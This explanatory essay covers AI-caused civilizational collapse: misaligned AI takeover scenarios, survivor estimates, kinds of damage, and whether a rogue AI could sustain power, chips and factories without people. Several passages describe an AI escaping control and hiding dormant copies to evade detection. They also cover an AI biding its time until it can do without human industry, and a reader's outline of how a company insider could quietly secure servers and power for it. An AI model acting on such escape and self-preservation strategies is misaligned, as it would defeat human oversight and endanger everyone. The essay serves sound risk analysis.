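# Rebuilding Civilization After an AI Catastrophe, and Whether the Catastrophe Would Recur

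## What is a survivable AI catastrophe, and what would count as recovery?

In a survivable AI catastrophe, artificial intelligence causes a disaster that wrecks industrial society but leaves many people alive. No such catastrophe has happened. Researchers who study the possibility want to know whether the survivors could rebuild, and whether the society they built would make the same kind of AI again.

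Suppose a group of AI systems running in data centres on several continents escapes human control. The systems copy themselves across networks and break into power stations and military command. Governments stop them by cutting the electricity and communications they depend on and keeping both off for months. By then, a nuclear exchange has destroyed dozens of cities, much of the grid is beyond repair, fuel and fertilizer no longer reach the farms, and billions of people have starved. Two billion remain, few of them with electric light. The philosopher William MacAskill counts failed bids for power of roughly this kind among the ways AI could collapse civilization without causing extinction.

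The AI systems in this story are misaligned, meaning they pursue aims that their developers and users did not intend. Alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct match what people intend, and also the research on how to do so. If these systems had won, it would have been a takeover. Ryan Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), published by the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, uses that word for misaligned AI seizing "effectively all power" by means other than honest trade with people. Discussions of takeover often assume a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds people at almost every mental task.

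The two billion live through a collapse, a large and lasting loss of the industry, institutions and organization that sustain modern society. Definitions vary. The entry *civilizational collapse* on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, also includes a drastic fall in population alone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) instead defines collapse by lost capacities and sets no numerical threshold. A plague that killed half of humanity while the factories kept running would be a collapse under the Forum's definition but not under the paper's.

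An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, so it can have survivors. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) gives the example of a war or pandemic that reduces a much smaller humanity to subsistence, after which advanced technology never returns. A collapse is therefore existential only if people never recover, and nobody living through one could be sure of that. Greaves likewise notes that nobody observing a worldwide dictatorship soon after it took power could know that it would last. She leans towards a definition based on expected value, the average worth of the possible futures weighted by their probability. An event can then qualify by drastically lowering that average, even if humanity later gets lucky. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery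 is impossible.

The time of perils is the period in which a civilization can destroy itself but is not yet secure against doing so. In *fruit picking as an existential risk* (2025), Cooper, who posts online as Arepo, dates the present one from the first nuclear bombs in 1945.

Public estimates of AI risk often don't distinguish between these outcomes. People in the industry quote a "p(doom)", their guess at the probability of disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that some of them mean extinction, while others include collapse or loss of control over society. A p(doom) of 20% could therefore mean a 20% chance that everyone dies, or a 20% chance of a wider range of disasters, including some that billions of people could survive.

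### What becomes of the AI

Survivors' prospects depend heavily on what happened to the AI. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control, which is that AI systems operate without any human direction and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The distinction between costly and impossible is useful, but it leaves out some differences that would matter a great deal to people trying to rebuild, so it helps to separate four outcomes.

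In the story above, people defeat the AI, but both the AI and the defence against it do great damage. The most drastic responses Gruetzemacher considers include shutting down power and production, accepting catastrophic collateral damage to avoid something worse. The survivors are left with ruins, but no AI is still working against them.

An AI may also fail along with the industry it needs. Today's systems run on data centres, networks and power stations, so a catastrophe that destroys enough of these would stop the AI even if nobody had defeated it. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that AI can cause a disaster without being hostile or conscious, through misuse, careless organizations or competitive pressure. Someone might use an obedient system to design a pathogen, or many automated systems might compete for energy or money so fast that essential services fail before people can step in. A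 misaligned AI that planned ahead would presumably try not to destroy its own power supply, so an AI seems more likely to fail with its infrastructure when the catastrophe comes from an accident, misuse or a reckless system.

The AI may also survive with limited reach. It may control some territory or a few sites with their own power, or it may persist only as dormant copies on scattered devices, a possibility Gruetzemacher raises for hostile systems that people have contained but not eradicated. Survivors can begin rebuilding under these conditions, but when they restore the grid and the networks, they also restore what the AI needs.

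Finally, the AI may survive in full control, with people still alive under it. This is the only case in which recovery is impossible by definition. If the AI holds effectively all power, people cannot decide to rebuild and carry out that decision. They might have electricity, medicine and comfortable houses, but only with the AI's permission. Gruetzemacher describes the cases where regaining control is impossible as ranging from dystopias to the complete marginalization of humanity, locked in indefinitely. If the AI later broke down or handed power back, it would no longer be in full control, and the survivors' position would change.

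In the other three outcomes, whether people recover depends on food, materials, knowledge and, where an AI is still running, its behaviour. They may well not recover, but the description of the catastrophe alone isn't enough to tell.

### Four meanings of recovery

Writers on the subject rarely define "recovery", and Cooper notes that no standard definition exists. MacAskill asks whether humanity would eventually regain today's level of technology, and "recovery" is best understood in that sense when used without qualification. He calls a fall in technology to the level of at least 100 years earlier a "catastrophic setback". The 100-year figure is a convention, and some of his readers would lower it to ten years, arguing that even a short setback could force a society to repeat much of the time of perils.

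Luisa Rodriguez set a lower bar for recovery, the return of industry. Her draft from 2019–2020, which she later published with a warning that parts of it were probably wrong, begins by asking about current technology, but it estimates recovery time mainly from how long history took to get from farming to the industrial revolution. Cooper, writing as Arepo (2022), had noted this shift in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, and found something similar in MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, which discusses recovery only as far as the first industrial revolution. A society with the railways and textile mills of 1850 would have recovered its industry but would still be far from making a microchip, so an optimistic estimate for industry is weak evidence of when, or whether, such a society could build advanced AI.

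Cooper instead defines a civilization as recovered when it regains technology up to, but not beyond, the point where it could cause its own collapse. If the present time of perils began in 1945, a society with atomic bombs and only the most primitive computers would qualify, because it could already ruin itself. It would be decades behind today's technology and would not yet have dangerous AI.

A rebuilt society may not match any single period in the old one's history. Lewis Dartnell, whose book *The Knowledge* is about restarting civilization from scratch, imagines a mixture of eras in which old-fashioned windmills and waterwheels generate electricity for local grids. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid the comparison by asking whether people keep or regain enough capacity for a viable human future, whatever its machines and institutions look like.

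In the most demanding sense, recovery means that a civilization has permanently left the time of perils. MacAskill's example is a stable, aligned superintelligence together with reasonably good global government. Cooper sets a more distant goal, which he calls "flourishing": a civilization settled around many stars for much of the time that the universe remains habitable. Both writers choose such demanding standards because they are longtermists, who give great weight to the far future. Arepo is concerned with the chance that civilization ever reaches the stars after a catastrophe, rather than whether anyone could "reinvent the iPhone". Someone who cares mainly about the survivors and their grandchildren could reasonably define recovery as having clean water and reliable harvests.

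One need not share Cooper's ambitions to accept the underlying point, which is that a society can regain its industry, its technology and its power of self-destruction and still be lost. The climb back leads into the time of perils, and the second passage could end worse than the first. Cooper accordingly splits the chance of eventual flourishing after a catastrophe into two factors:

P(flourishing after the catastrophe) = P(recovery) × P(flourishing, given recovery)

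For illustration, if the chance of recovery were 90% and the chance of then getting through safely were 50%, the overall chance would be 45%. Cooper finds a fairly large literature on recovery and almost nothing on getting through safely afterward, and suspects people assume that a civilization that has done it once can do it as often as necessary.

Humanity could also lose everything without another disaster. Greaves lists a permanent totalitarian regime, kept in place by advanced technology, among the existential catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a large and healthy population could permanently lose its influence over civilization's direction, and that this could happen even if a collapse were recoverable. Societies in either condition might still score very well on a purely technological test.

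### How likely are survivors?

Whether anyone survives an AI catastrophe depends largely on whether the AI completes its takeover. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where forecasters and specialists debated threats to humanity, a common objection to extinction by AI was that killing nearly everyone is extremely hard. People live in remote and harsh places that a nuclear or biological attack could miss. AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* replies that a completed takeover, unlike an attack, does not end. A superintelligence in uncontested control could keep doubling its factories and power plants until their waste heat scorched the planet, or take the Earth apart for materials, killing people without targeting them. The article allows for survivors if someone stops the attempt partway or if the AI cares a little about people.

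Greenblatt guesses that a successful AI takeover would kill about 50% of people, averaged over the ways it might go, and would cause extinction about 25% of the time. He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, but he does explain where the figures come from.

The largest share comes from industrial expansion. Greenblatt agrees that expansion would kill everyone if the AI had no reason to prevent it. But he argues that sparing people would probably delay the expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, so even a faint preference for keeping people alive might be enough. He thinks such a preference is about 85% likely, either because the AI cares slightly about people or because another powerful party would reward it for acting as if it did. He also sees a 20% chance that the preference fails to help, for instance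 because the AI is in a hurry or because several AIs are competing to expand their industry. That leaves roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. After adjusting for the chance that the AI cares much more or doesn't want to expand quickly, he estimates a 15% chance of extinction from this cause and an expected death toll of about 30% of people.

The takeover itself could also be lethal. Killing people may make victory easier or more secure, especially for a weaker AI, and failed attempts could kill many. If expansion does not cause extinction, Greenblatt expects takeover attempts to kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. He adds a 4% chance of extinction from an AI that actively wants people dead, or wants to change them so much that it amounts to killing them. Together with the risk from expansion, these put the chance of extinction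 at roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average, which adds about 25 percentage points and brings expected deaths to around half of all people.

Nearly everything here depends on whether a misaligned AI would care even slightly about people. A reader who replied to Greenblatt's notes put the probability at no more than 10–15%, arguing that concern for actual living people, rather than some easily produced imitation of them, is a precise thing to instil, and that developers who could instil it would probably have prevented the takeover. If that figure replaced 85%, industrial expansion would kill almost everyone after most takeovers. Both figures are guesses, and no experiment decides between them.

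Levin, another respondent, disagrees with Greenblatt about the middle of the range. He puts 63% on superintelligence killing fewer than 1% of people, 29% on it killing everyone or leaving only a tiny remnant in zoo-like captivity, and 8% on anything between 1% and 99%. These figures also cover futures with no takeover, so the 8% isn't directly comparable to Greenblatt's numbers. Given a takeover, Levin expects about 89% of people to die. That matches his percentages if takeovers account for the 29% and the 8%, and if half of humanity dies on average in the middle group, since (29 + 4) ÷ 37 is about 0.89. Under those assumptions, the middle group makes up about 22% of his takeovers. Greenblatt has people surviving in 75% of his, though that includes some takeovers in which few people die.

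Levin's main argument is that an AI catastrophe is unlikely to kill about half of humanity and stop there. He compares it with airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, about half of the fatal ones kill everyone aboard, and only a small minority kill something like 35% or 50%. Similarly, an AI would kill billions and then stop only if its abilities and intentions fell within a narrow range. He also expects that people faced with boiling oceans would fight, and would either beat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Hospitals, armies and power grids hold deaths down until something overwhelms them, and then deaths can jump. When current AI systems defy people, they often seem to have lapsed into an erratic or malicious persona, so Levin is wary of assuming that a rogue superintelligence would calmly work out how few resources sparing humanity would take.

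The point about resistance seriously weakens Greenblatt's argument, since sparing people takes little effort only if they cause no trouble, although an AI with overwhelming power might disarm them without killing them. The airliner comparison is weaker because passengers share one cabin and one impact, while humanity is spread over every continent and varies enormously in how much it depends on electricity and imported food. Levin's argument is also about a superintelligence, and it has much less force when applied to an AI weak enough to lose, or careless enough to bring down its own power supply. Catastrophes caused by such an AI would kill largely through hunger, cold and disease, which strike unevenly, so some people would probably survive.

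Surveys have estimated the risk of AI catastrophe using a threshold that includes both extinction and survivable disasters. The expert panel in Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gave probabilities for AI directly causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, which could mean extinction or a disaster with seven billion survivors. An earlier forecasting tournament used the same threshold but required the deaths to occur within a five-year period. The median specialist in that tournament gave AI a 12% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100, compared with about 2% from the median superforecaster, a forecaster with a strong record of accuracy.

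The survivors in Greenblatt's 75% estimate live under an AI that holds all the power, so the figure is not the chance that people get to start again. They might live in a shelter on a planet whose oceans have boiled away, or as digital copies, since Greenblatt does not count people as dead if they agreed to continue that way. The AI would decide whether any of them could rebuild, and it might tolerate remote settlements only while they stayed primitive. Survivors would be free to try if the AI lost, broke down or controlled only part of the world, but neither Greenblatt nor Levin gives a separate probability for those cases.

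## What would an AI-caused collapse leave behind?

The death toll alone is a bad guide to how soon survivors could rebuild. A plague and a nuclear war could kill the same number of people, but the plague would leave more houses, tractors and warehouses than the survivors could use. The war would leave much of that in rubble, and the next few harvests would be poor or fail altogether.

Taxonomies of AI catastrophe mostly sort by cause. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts by who intended the killing: a state, an institution such as a company, a few individuals, the AI itself, or no one. It covers events that kill all or almost all of humanity, but most of its scenarios include a collapse before that point and could end there. Sienicki and Sienicki sort by how harm spreads, such as through failing infrastructure, military escalation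 or the misuse of biology.

Neither scheme describes what survivors would have to work with, since the same intent can lead to several kinds of damage. Research on other global disasters comes closer. *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of which regions could best withstand a catastrophe, distinguishes between loss of sunlight, loss of infrastructure, and disease. Advanced AI adds a fourth possibility, that expanding industry ruins the environment.

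### An engineered pandemic

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, led a small team that examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or climate change. The team did not study survivable collapse, but its reasons for expecting survivors are useful here. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought an engineered pandemic could come close to killing everyone, but the main obstacle to extinction is that some communities would isolate themselves.

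The buildings, machines, fields and libraries would still be there, but many of the people who understood them would be dead. Suppose 10,000 people can repair a certain kind of chip-making machine. A plague that killed 99% of people at random would leave about 100 of them, scattered across several continents with no flights between them, and a plague that killed 99.99% would leave about one.

The machines would not keep running by themselves, either. Jehn and colleagues warn in their review that the loss of essential workers, broken supply chains and famine could raise the death toll far above that of the disease alone. According to *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023), one possible cause of a worldwide grid failure is a pandemic so frightening that people stop going to work. Survivors could start rebuilding once the infection had passed,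 living partly off supplies the dead had left, but those supplies would run down.

Who survived would matter a great deal. During Covid-19, according to Jehn and colleagues, the more democratic island nations controlled their borders more effectively and had fewer deaths. If a country like New Zealand closed itself off in time, it would keep its doctors, electricians and chemists, along with the institutions that train them. Its people would have a far better start than the same number of survivors chosen at random across the world. But if an attacker spread a disease everywhere at once, the islands would have much less warning than they had with Covid.

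### Nuclear war

In one of Critch and Tsimerman's stories, governments give drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation. One border violation sets off a chain of retaliation, and leaders who want to stop it look weak. The machines keep fighting as the populations they defend die out. Weapons that no surviving government controls might keep survivors of such a war out of parts of the country. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a more ordinary danger, that automation leaves less time to check a warning before leaders decide whether to use strategic weapons.

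Vermeer's team concluded that launching all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads would probably still leave survivors, partly because the warheads could not irradiate all the farmland. Soot from burning cities would block sunlight and spread hunger far beyond the bombed areas. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could cut world crop yields by up to 90% in the worst year.

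Their own model simulates a smaller war, between India and Pakistan, that puts 37 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. Most countries lose between half and all of their food imports, mainly because harvests fail in the big exporting countries. The model reduces each country's exports in proportion to the drop in its yields. A government with hungry citizens might well export nothing, so the actual losses could be larger.

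The bombs would also destroy much of the industry, many of the archives and a disproportionate share of the specialists, because these are concentrated in cities. Countries outside the war would keep theirs. The damage to farmland would be mostly temporary. In the climate simulations behind the trade study, the worst harvests come in the third year after the war, so farmers in places that escaped the bombing would face failed harvests for years rather than generations.

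Whether people could survive those years would depend on what else still worked. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) assumes that farming stops everywhere while infrastructure stays intact. It focuses on the United States, whose large food stocks would give it time to scale up alternative foods and whose varied industry might function without trade. But the United States is also an obvious target in a nuclear war, and the study acknowledges that a real conflict would also damage infrastructure and kill people.

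### Failure of power grids and networks

An AI could cause this kind of damage directly. In one RAND scenario, AI controls robots and drones as well as the systems that run water and power supplies. People trying to stop an AI could also cause it. Gruetzemacher ranks the infrastructure that AI depends on roughly by how much shutting down each part would harm people. Data centres rank lowest, followed by networks, robots, factories and electricity. A network outage lasting days could break supply chains, and an emergency power shutdown would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people.

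Such measures might do all this harm and still fail. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers what the United States could do at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. Shutting down the internet would disrupt finance, public safety and industrial control systems. The shutdown would probably be incomplete. At best it would contain the AI, and people would then have to hunt down the remaining copies without the internet to coordinate their search. An electromagnetic pulse from nuclear explosions high above the ground could cripple the grid while leaving well-shielded computers working. Other nuclear powers might also mistake it for a first strike. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable.

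If the grid did fail worldwide, most people would still be alive the next morning, with their skills, factories and paper records, but food would run short later. Moersdorf and colleagues used global data on wheat, maize, rice and soya yields, and on farmers' use of fertilizer, pesticide, irrigation and machinery, to estimate yields without the industrial inputs. Yields would fall by 15–37%, depending on the crop, in the first year, while farmers ration their stocks, and by 35–48% once the stocks run out. Some parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia would lose up to 75%, while most African countries would lose much less. The worst hunger could therefore be in the places with the most factories and engineers.

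Losing about half the harvest might be survivable, because people could eat much of the maize and soya that now feeds animals. But these figures cover only what is grown, and a city can starve while grain rots a few hundred kilometres away. In their trade study, Jehn and colleagues find that most countries would lose 25–50% of their food imports after an infrastructure failure, which looks milder than the nuclear case. However, the model includes only the fall in yields, not the wider breakdown of industry. Without fuel or working ports, much of the remaining trade would stop too.

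Engineers could start repairs at once, so this is the most hopeful case if the outage is short. The main difficulty would be replacing large transformers, which manufacturers often build to order. Each takes 12–24 months to make, even when the factories have power.

### Runaway industrial expansion

In Critch and Tsimerman's story about unintended deaths, robots take over nearly all paid work and also become industry's main customers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food. Pollution that is harmless to machines builds up, people no longer have the money or votes to stop it, and most of them starve.

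Vermeer, by contrast, writes in Scientific American that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. The team thought ordinary climate change would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but an AI would have to produce them on purpose and evade international monitoring. The two accounts disagree because Vermeer assumes governments could still stop an AI they caught, whereas in the other story people have already given up so much power that robots own the economy.

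Machinery would be plentiful after such a catastrophe, though people might not control any of it. Records might survive in the machines' data centres. Few people would have practised a skilled trade in years. Nobody could rebuild while the machines' expansion continued. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* adds that an AI in control would be in no hurry to carry out its plans.

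If the expansion stopped early, survivors might have plenty of electricity and too little soil. Industry can make some food without fields, including protein grown on natural gas and sugar made from wood, but the survivors would have to learn to run the machines. If the expansion had changed the atmosphere, they might have to wait centuries for it to recover, because the gases Vermeer describes persist for hundreds or thousands of years.

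### Computers that survivors cannot trust

After a war with an AI, engineers who switch surviving equipment back on to see what works could also revive any dormant copies of the AI, a risk they wouldn't face after a solar storm. In Gruetzemacher's example, a program left on household devices monitors for signs that the emergency is easing, then restarts the AI, which has learned from its first defeat.

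A lack of activity would not prove that the AI was gone, because a hidden system would have good reason to avoid detection. Survivors could be nearly sure they were safe only if they replaced the network and computing hardware or kept it disconnected indefinitely. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would go that far unless the damage had been nearly existential, but a global collapse might be that severe. By then, the survivors might have no way to make new chips. They could repair the grid with old computers that might be dangerous, or try to repair it without computers.

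Gruetzemacher suggests restarting machines in a restricted "safe mode" while specialists check them. An isolated computer that calculates loads for a power station is much less dangerous than the same computer on a network. A system reassembled from household devices might need too much computation and run very slowly, and with most devices dead after a collapse, it might not run at all. So the threat is probably greatest where the most equipment survived, which is also where recovery would otherwise be fastest.

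### Several kinds of damage at once

AI is changing how biological, cyber and nuclear dangers spread and interact, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks*. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish two ways failures can coincide. Several systems may fail from a common cause, as when hospitals, banks and power companies all rely on the same flawed model, or one failure may lead to another, as when a power cut stops the water pumps.

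Coincidence alone does not raise the average loss. If L₁ is the number of deaths from one disaster and L₂ the number from another, with no death counted twice, then

E[L₁ + L₂] = E[L₁] + E[L₂]

where E means the average over everything that might happen. This holds whether or not the disasters tend to strike together. The trouble is that each may become deadlier in the other's presence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a loss of sunlight alone kills one billion people and a grid failure alone kills another billion. If both happen together and kill five billion, the equation still works, but only if L₁ and L₂ reflect the deaths in the combined disaster. Anyone who studied the two separately and added the results would be three billion short.

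Moersdorf and colleagues point out that most alternative foods for years without sunlight depend on industry in some way. If industry failed instead, people would have to adapt traditional farming, which needs sunlight. Losing sunlight and industry together could therefore remove both ways of feeding people.

We have some reason to expect combined failures when the cause is an AI, since an AI fighting for control may attack in several ways, and people may shut down the grid in response. Sienicki and Sienicki do not claim, however, that combined failures are likelier than a single overwhelming one. Places that are safe from one disaster may be exposed to the next. Jehn and colleagues found in their review that nowhere on Earth is resilient to every kind of catastrophe. Australia does well against the widest range, but even Australia would need trade and international cooperation.

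### Skills lost before the collapse

People may also have lost practical skills before the disaster. Gruetzemacher calls one route to losing control "slow capture", in which human competence and oversight decay over years of dependence on AI. In the extreme case, people lack the skills to survive without the systems and cannot agree to switch them off. Gruetzemacher presents this as a scenario and does not measure how much skill people have lost so far.

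Even good measurements of today's workers would answer only part of the question. A doctor who reads scans less accurately without software still knows anatomy, and might recover the skill with practice. It would be much worse if a trade stopped training people for a generation and everyone who could do the work unaided had died. The date of the collapse therefore matters, because one in 2027 would leave many engineers who trained before capable AI existed, while one in 2060 might leave very few.

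AI would also add to a loss of farming skills that began with industrial agriculture. Most people in rich countries no longer need to produce food, so few of them could run a farm without fuel or fertilizer. Moersdorf and colleagues say that farmers' knowledge affects yields, but their model does not include it. If farmers had handed their decisions to automated systems before the grid failed, harvests could be worse than the model predicts.

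### How the prospects compare

The table gives rough judgements. The first three rows cover cases in which only one kind of damage occurs and no hostile AI is still active.

| Damage | What remains | Main obstacle | When rebuilding could start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Buildings, machines, farmland, records | Too few people with the right skills | Once infection has passed; best where whole communities survive |
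| Nuclear war | Industry and specialists outside the war zone | Years of failed harvests; ruined cities | After several hungry years in spared countries, later elsewhere |
| Grid and network failure | Most people, factories and paper records | Food distribution; slow repairs | At once, if food lasts |
| Runaway industrial expansion | Machines that people may not control | Lost farmland, perhaps a changed climate | Only after expansion stops, possibly centuries later |
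| Several at once | Depends on the mixture | Each disaster removes remedies for the others | Usually later than after any one of them alone |

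## Could an AI keep running once human industry had failed?

An AI still running after the collapse could hinder rebuilding only while it had electricity, working chips and some way to act on the world. People currently provide nearly all of this. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), a debate in the magazine Asterisk, Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organization METR guesses that today's AI systems depend on the work of tens of millions of people.

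AI Impacts, a research group, concludes from this dependence that an AI that killed everyone would probably doom itself too. Its post responds to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote that losing to a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. If that happened today, nobody would staff the power stations or replace broken parts. GPUs, the processors that run most AI, would wear out in about five to seven years, and nobody could make more.

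The post is about extinction, but most of its argument also applies to a collapse. The AI needs working power stations and chip factories, which two billion hungry survivors might be unable to run. But an AI that could pay or threaten the survivors would still have some labour.

AI Impacts answers several objections. An AI might work out how to run industry by itself, but it would be risking its existence on skills it had never tried, which even a robot with perfect dexterity would have to learn. It could practise first, but people would notice an AI making semiconductors much more easily than one lying about its aims. It could persuade or force skilled workers to help, but it would need a great many of them, spread around the world. An AI without long-term goals might not care about surviving, though it would also have less reason to seize power.

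One reader of the AI Impacts post complains that it never considers the problem from the AI's side, and argues that an AI that wanted to survive would look for partial solutions. The reader suggests asking how a person with as much influence as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company could help an AI keep running without people. Such a person could, for instance, order extra servers or put a data centre beside its own power plant without alarming anyone. The reader agrees that the AI would need people for a while, but thinks the interesting question is how long.

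A capable AI would presumably foresee the danger and wait until it no longer needed human industry. But governments could cut the power before it was ready, a war could start for other reasons, or the AI could overestimate its own abilities.

### Electricity and cooling

Power would probably fail first, because an AI could not maintain the grid without an enormous workforce. The American grid has more than 600,000 circuit miles of transmission lines, 70,000 substations and 180 million power poles, according to Department of Energy researchers quoted in Pomeroy's *Should we turn the electricity grid over to AI*.

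An AI would not need most of human industry to keep running. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains that companies often connect a data centre to the grid and also build power plants for it. The developers of Stargate Abilene, a very large data centre in Texas, planned to power it at first with on-site gas generators. If the grid failed, those generators would run only as long as the pipeline kept supplying gas. A hydroelectric dam might run unattended for weeks or months, but nobody has good figures for this.

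Solar panels need no fuel and can last about 30 years. Suppose a server with eight GPUs draws 10 kilowatts, and panels produce a fifth of their rated output on average. The server would need 50 kilowatts of panels, or about 125 panels of 400 watts each, which would fit on roughly eight suburban roofs. The server would also need batteries, unless the AI ran only by day. Many rooftop systems shut off when the grid fails, so someone would have to rewire them. A competent electrician could do this, but an AI would need a robot or a human helper.

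The chips also need cooling. Google has used liquid cooling in every generation of its training supercomputers since 2018 (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, 2026). If the pumps failed, the chips would have to stop or run much more slowly. An AI in no hurry could accept the lower speed, which would also save power.

### How long the chips would last

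The five-to-seven-year figure seems to reflect when data centres choose to replace chips more than how long chips can physically last. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with limited power can earn more by replacing old chips with new ones that do more work per watt. An AI that could not get new chips would not have this reason to discard old ones.

Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, disputes some commentators' claim that GPUs last three years at most under heavy use. He traces the claim to an anonymous source in what was probably a paid interview. He notes that Google has reported using eight-year-old AI chips at full capacity, and cites records from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In Titan's coolest section, more than 95% of GPUs survived three years, and six-year survival ranged from above 90%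 in the best positions to above 60% in the worst.

Of Titan's 19,319 older GPUs, 4,220 failed, according to data in Min, Hong and colleagues' *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (2023). If all 19,319 had run for seven years, the loss would have been about 3.5% a year. Many ran for less time, so the true rate was higher.

Modern chips may be more fragile. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) reports that Nvidia's H100 has memory errors more than three times as often as the older A100. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* calculates a failure rate of about 9% a year from a training run at Meta that used 16,384 H100s. This may overstate how many chips failed permanently, because it counts faults that interrupted the run over 54 days, and some of those chips may have worked again after a restart. On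 the other hand, the chips were fairly new, and failures may become more common with age.

A worked example shows how much the AI's habits could matter. If a fraction *f* of the working chips fails each year, and nobody repairs or replaces them, then

share still working after *t* years = (1 − *f*)^*t*

We assume that 9% of the AI's chips fail each year under heavy use, and that running them cool and slowly halves the rate. The lower rate seems plausible because chip survival in the Titan records varied widely with position and temperature. Alternatively, the AI could run a third of its chips hard and store the rest as spares, assuming that stored chips do not deteriorate and that something can install them.

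| How the AI uses its stock | Running after 5 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All chips, heavy use (9% fail a year) | 62% | 39% | 15% |
| All chips, light use (4.5% fail a year) | 79% | 63% | 40% |
| One third in heavy use, two thirds as spares | 33% | 33% | 33% |

If 9% of running chips need replacing each year, two spares for every running chip would last 2 ÷ 0.09, or about 22 years. Running chips lightly makes them last longer but slows their computing, so the 40% in the second row would do less work than the same number running hard. But even 15% of a million chips is 150,000, about as many as in sixteen of Google's Ironwood supercomputers.

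The constant failure rate is the weakest assumption. On Titan, many failures came at around three and a half years, and nobody has run modern AI chips for 20 years. Jouppi and colleagues warn that ageing silicon can also make errors without any sign of failure, which could gradually corrupt the AI's work. They say the main threat to keeping their supercomputers available is the ordinary computers that control the AI chips, and a working GPU is unusable if its host computer, power supply or pump fails.

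The result is much bleaker if we count faults of every kind. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failures at 2–5% a month, many of which the vendor had to repair. At those rates, with no repairs, 5–30% of the equipment would still work after five years. AI does not yet solve this problem by itself. In the cluster described in *SIGMA* (2025), software automatically found and isolated faulty machines, but repairs still depended mainly on when an outside company could service them.

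An AI that could swap parts between broken servers might keep some chips running for decades, while one that could not reset a circuit breaker might stop within days.

### Chip factories, mines and robots

To last indefinitely, an AI would have to make new chips. AI Impacts notes that each step in making advanced GPUs depends on a few companies in different parts of the world, and that engineers learn much of the skill through apprenticeship. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Much of what they lacked would be tacit knowledge, which people use in practice but have never written down, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

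Cotra gives two reasons why AI might do better. Companies have a strong incentive to train AI on those tasks, because chipmakers already struggle to meet demand. Future AI may also learn much faster than today's systems, so it could read the textbooks, do the work badly at first and improve by trial and error. Both reasons depend on progress before the collapse, and an AI would still need materials and machinery for its experiments afterward.

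An AI might not have to copy today's chip factories. An electron-beam machine, which draws circuits directly on a chip, is far easier to build than the most advanced machines that print them with light, but it is far too slow for a company that has to compete on price. An AI with decades and no competitors could build many slow machines or accept worse chips. This would remove one of the hardest steps in chipmaking, but the AI would still need pure silicon, chemicals, vacuum equipment and a great deal of power.

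Those materials come from many places. Lee points out that if a factory needs something from a mine in Chile, someone has to be at that mine to do whatever the machines cannot. An AI that had taken over a single region might lack some essential mineral. Salvage could delay the problem, since a ruined city contains a lot of refined metal.

All this work requires people or robots to do it. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could rule over people without robots, but could not rule a world without people unless its robots could work independently. It identifies chip factories as the main difficulty. It also notes that people would see conventional robots and factories being built, and could attack them before the AI had finished.

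Robots are spreading quickly, but estimates of how quickly vary. Koetsier's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (2026) reports that nearly 25,000 humanoid robots were shipped in the first half of 2026. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) puts the figure at 19,100, while an industry body quoted in Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) says China alone shipped more than 40,000.

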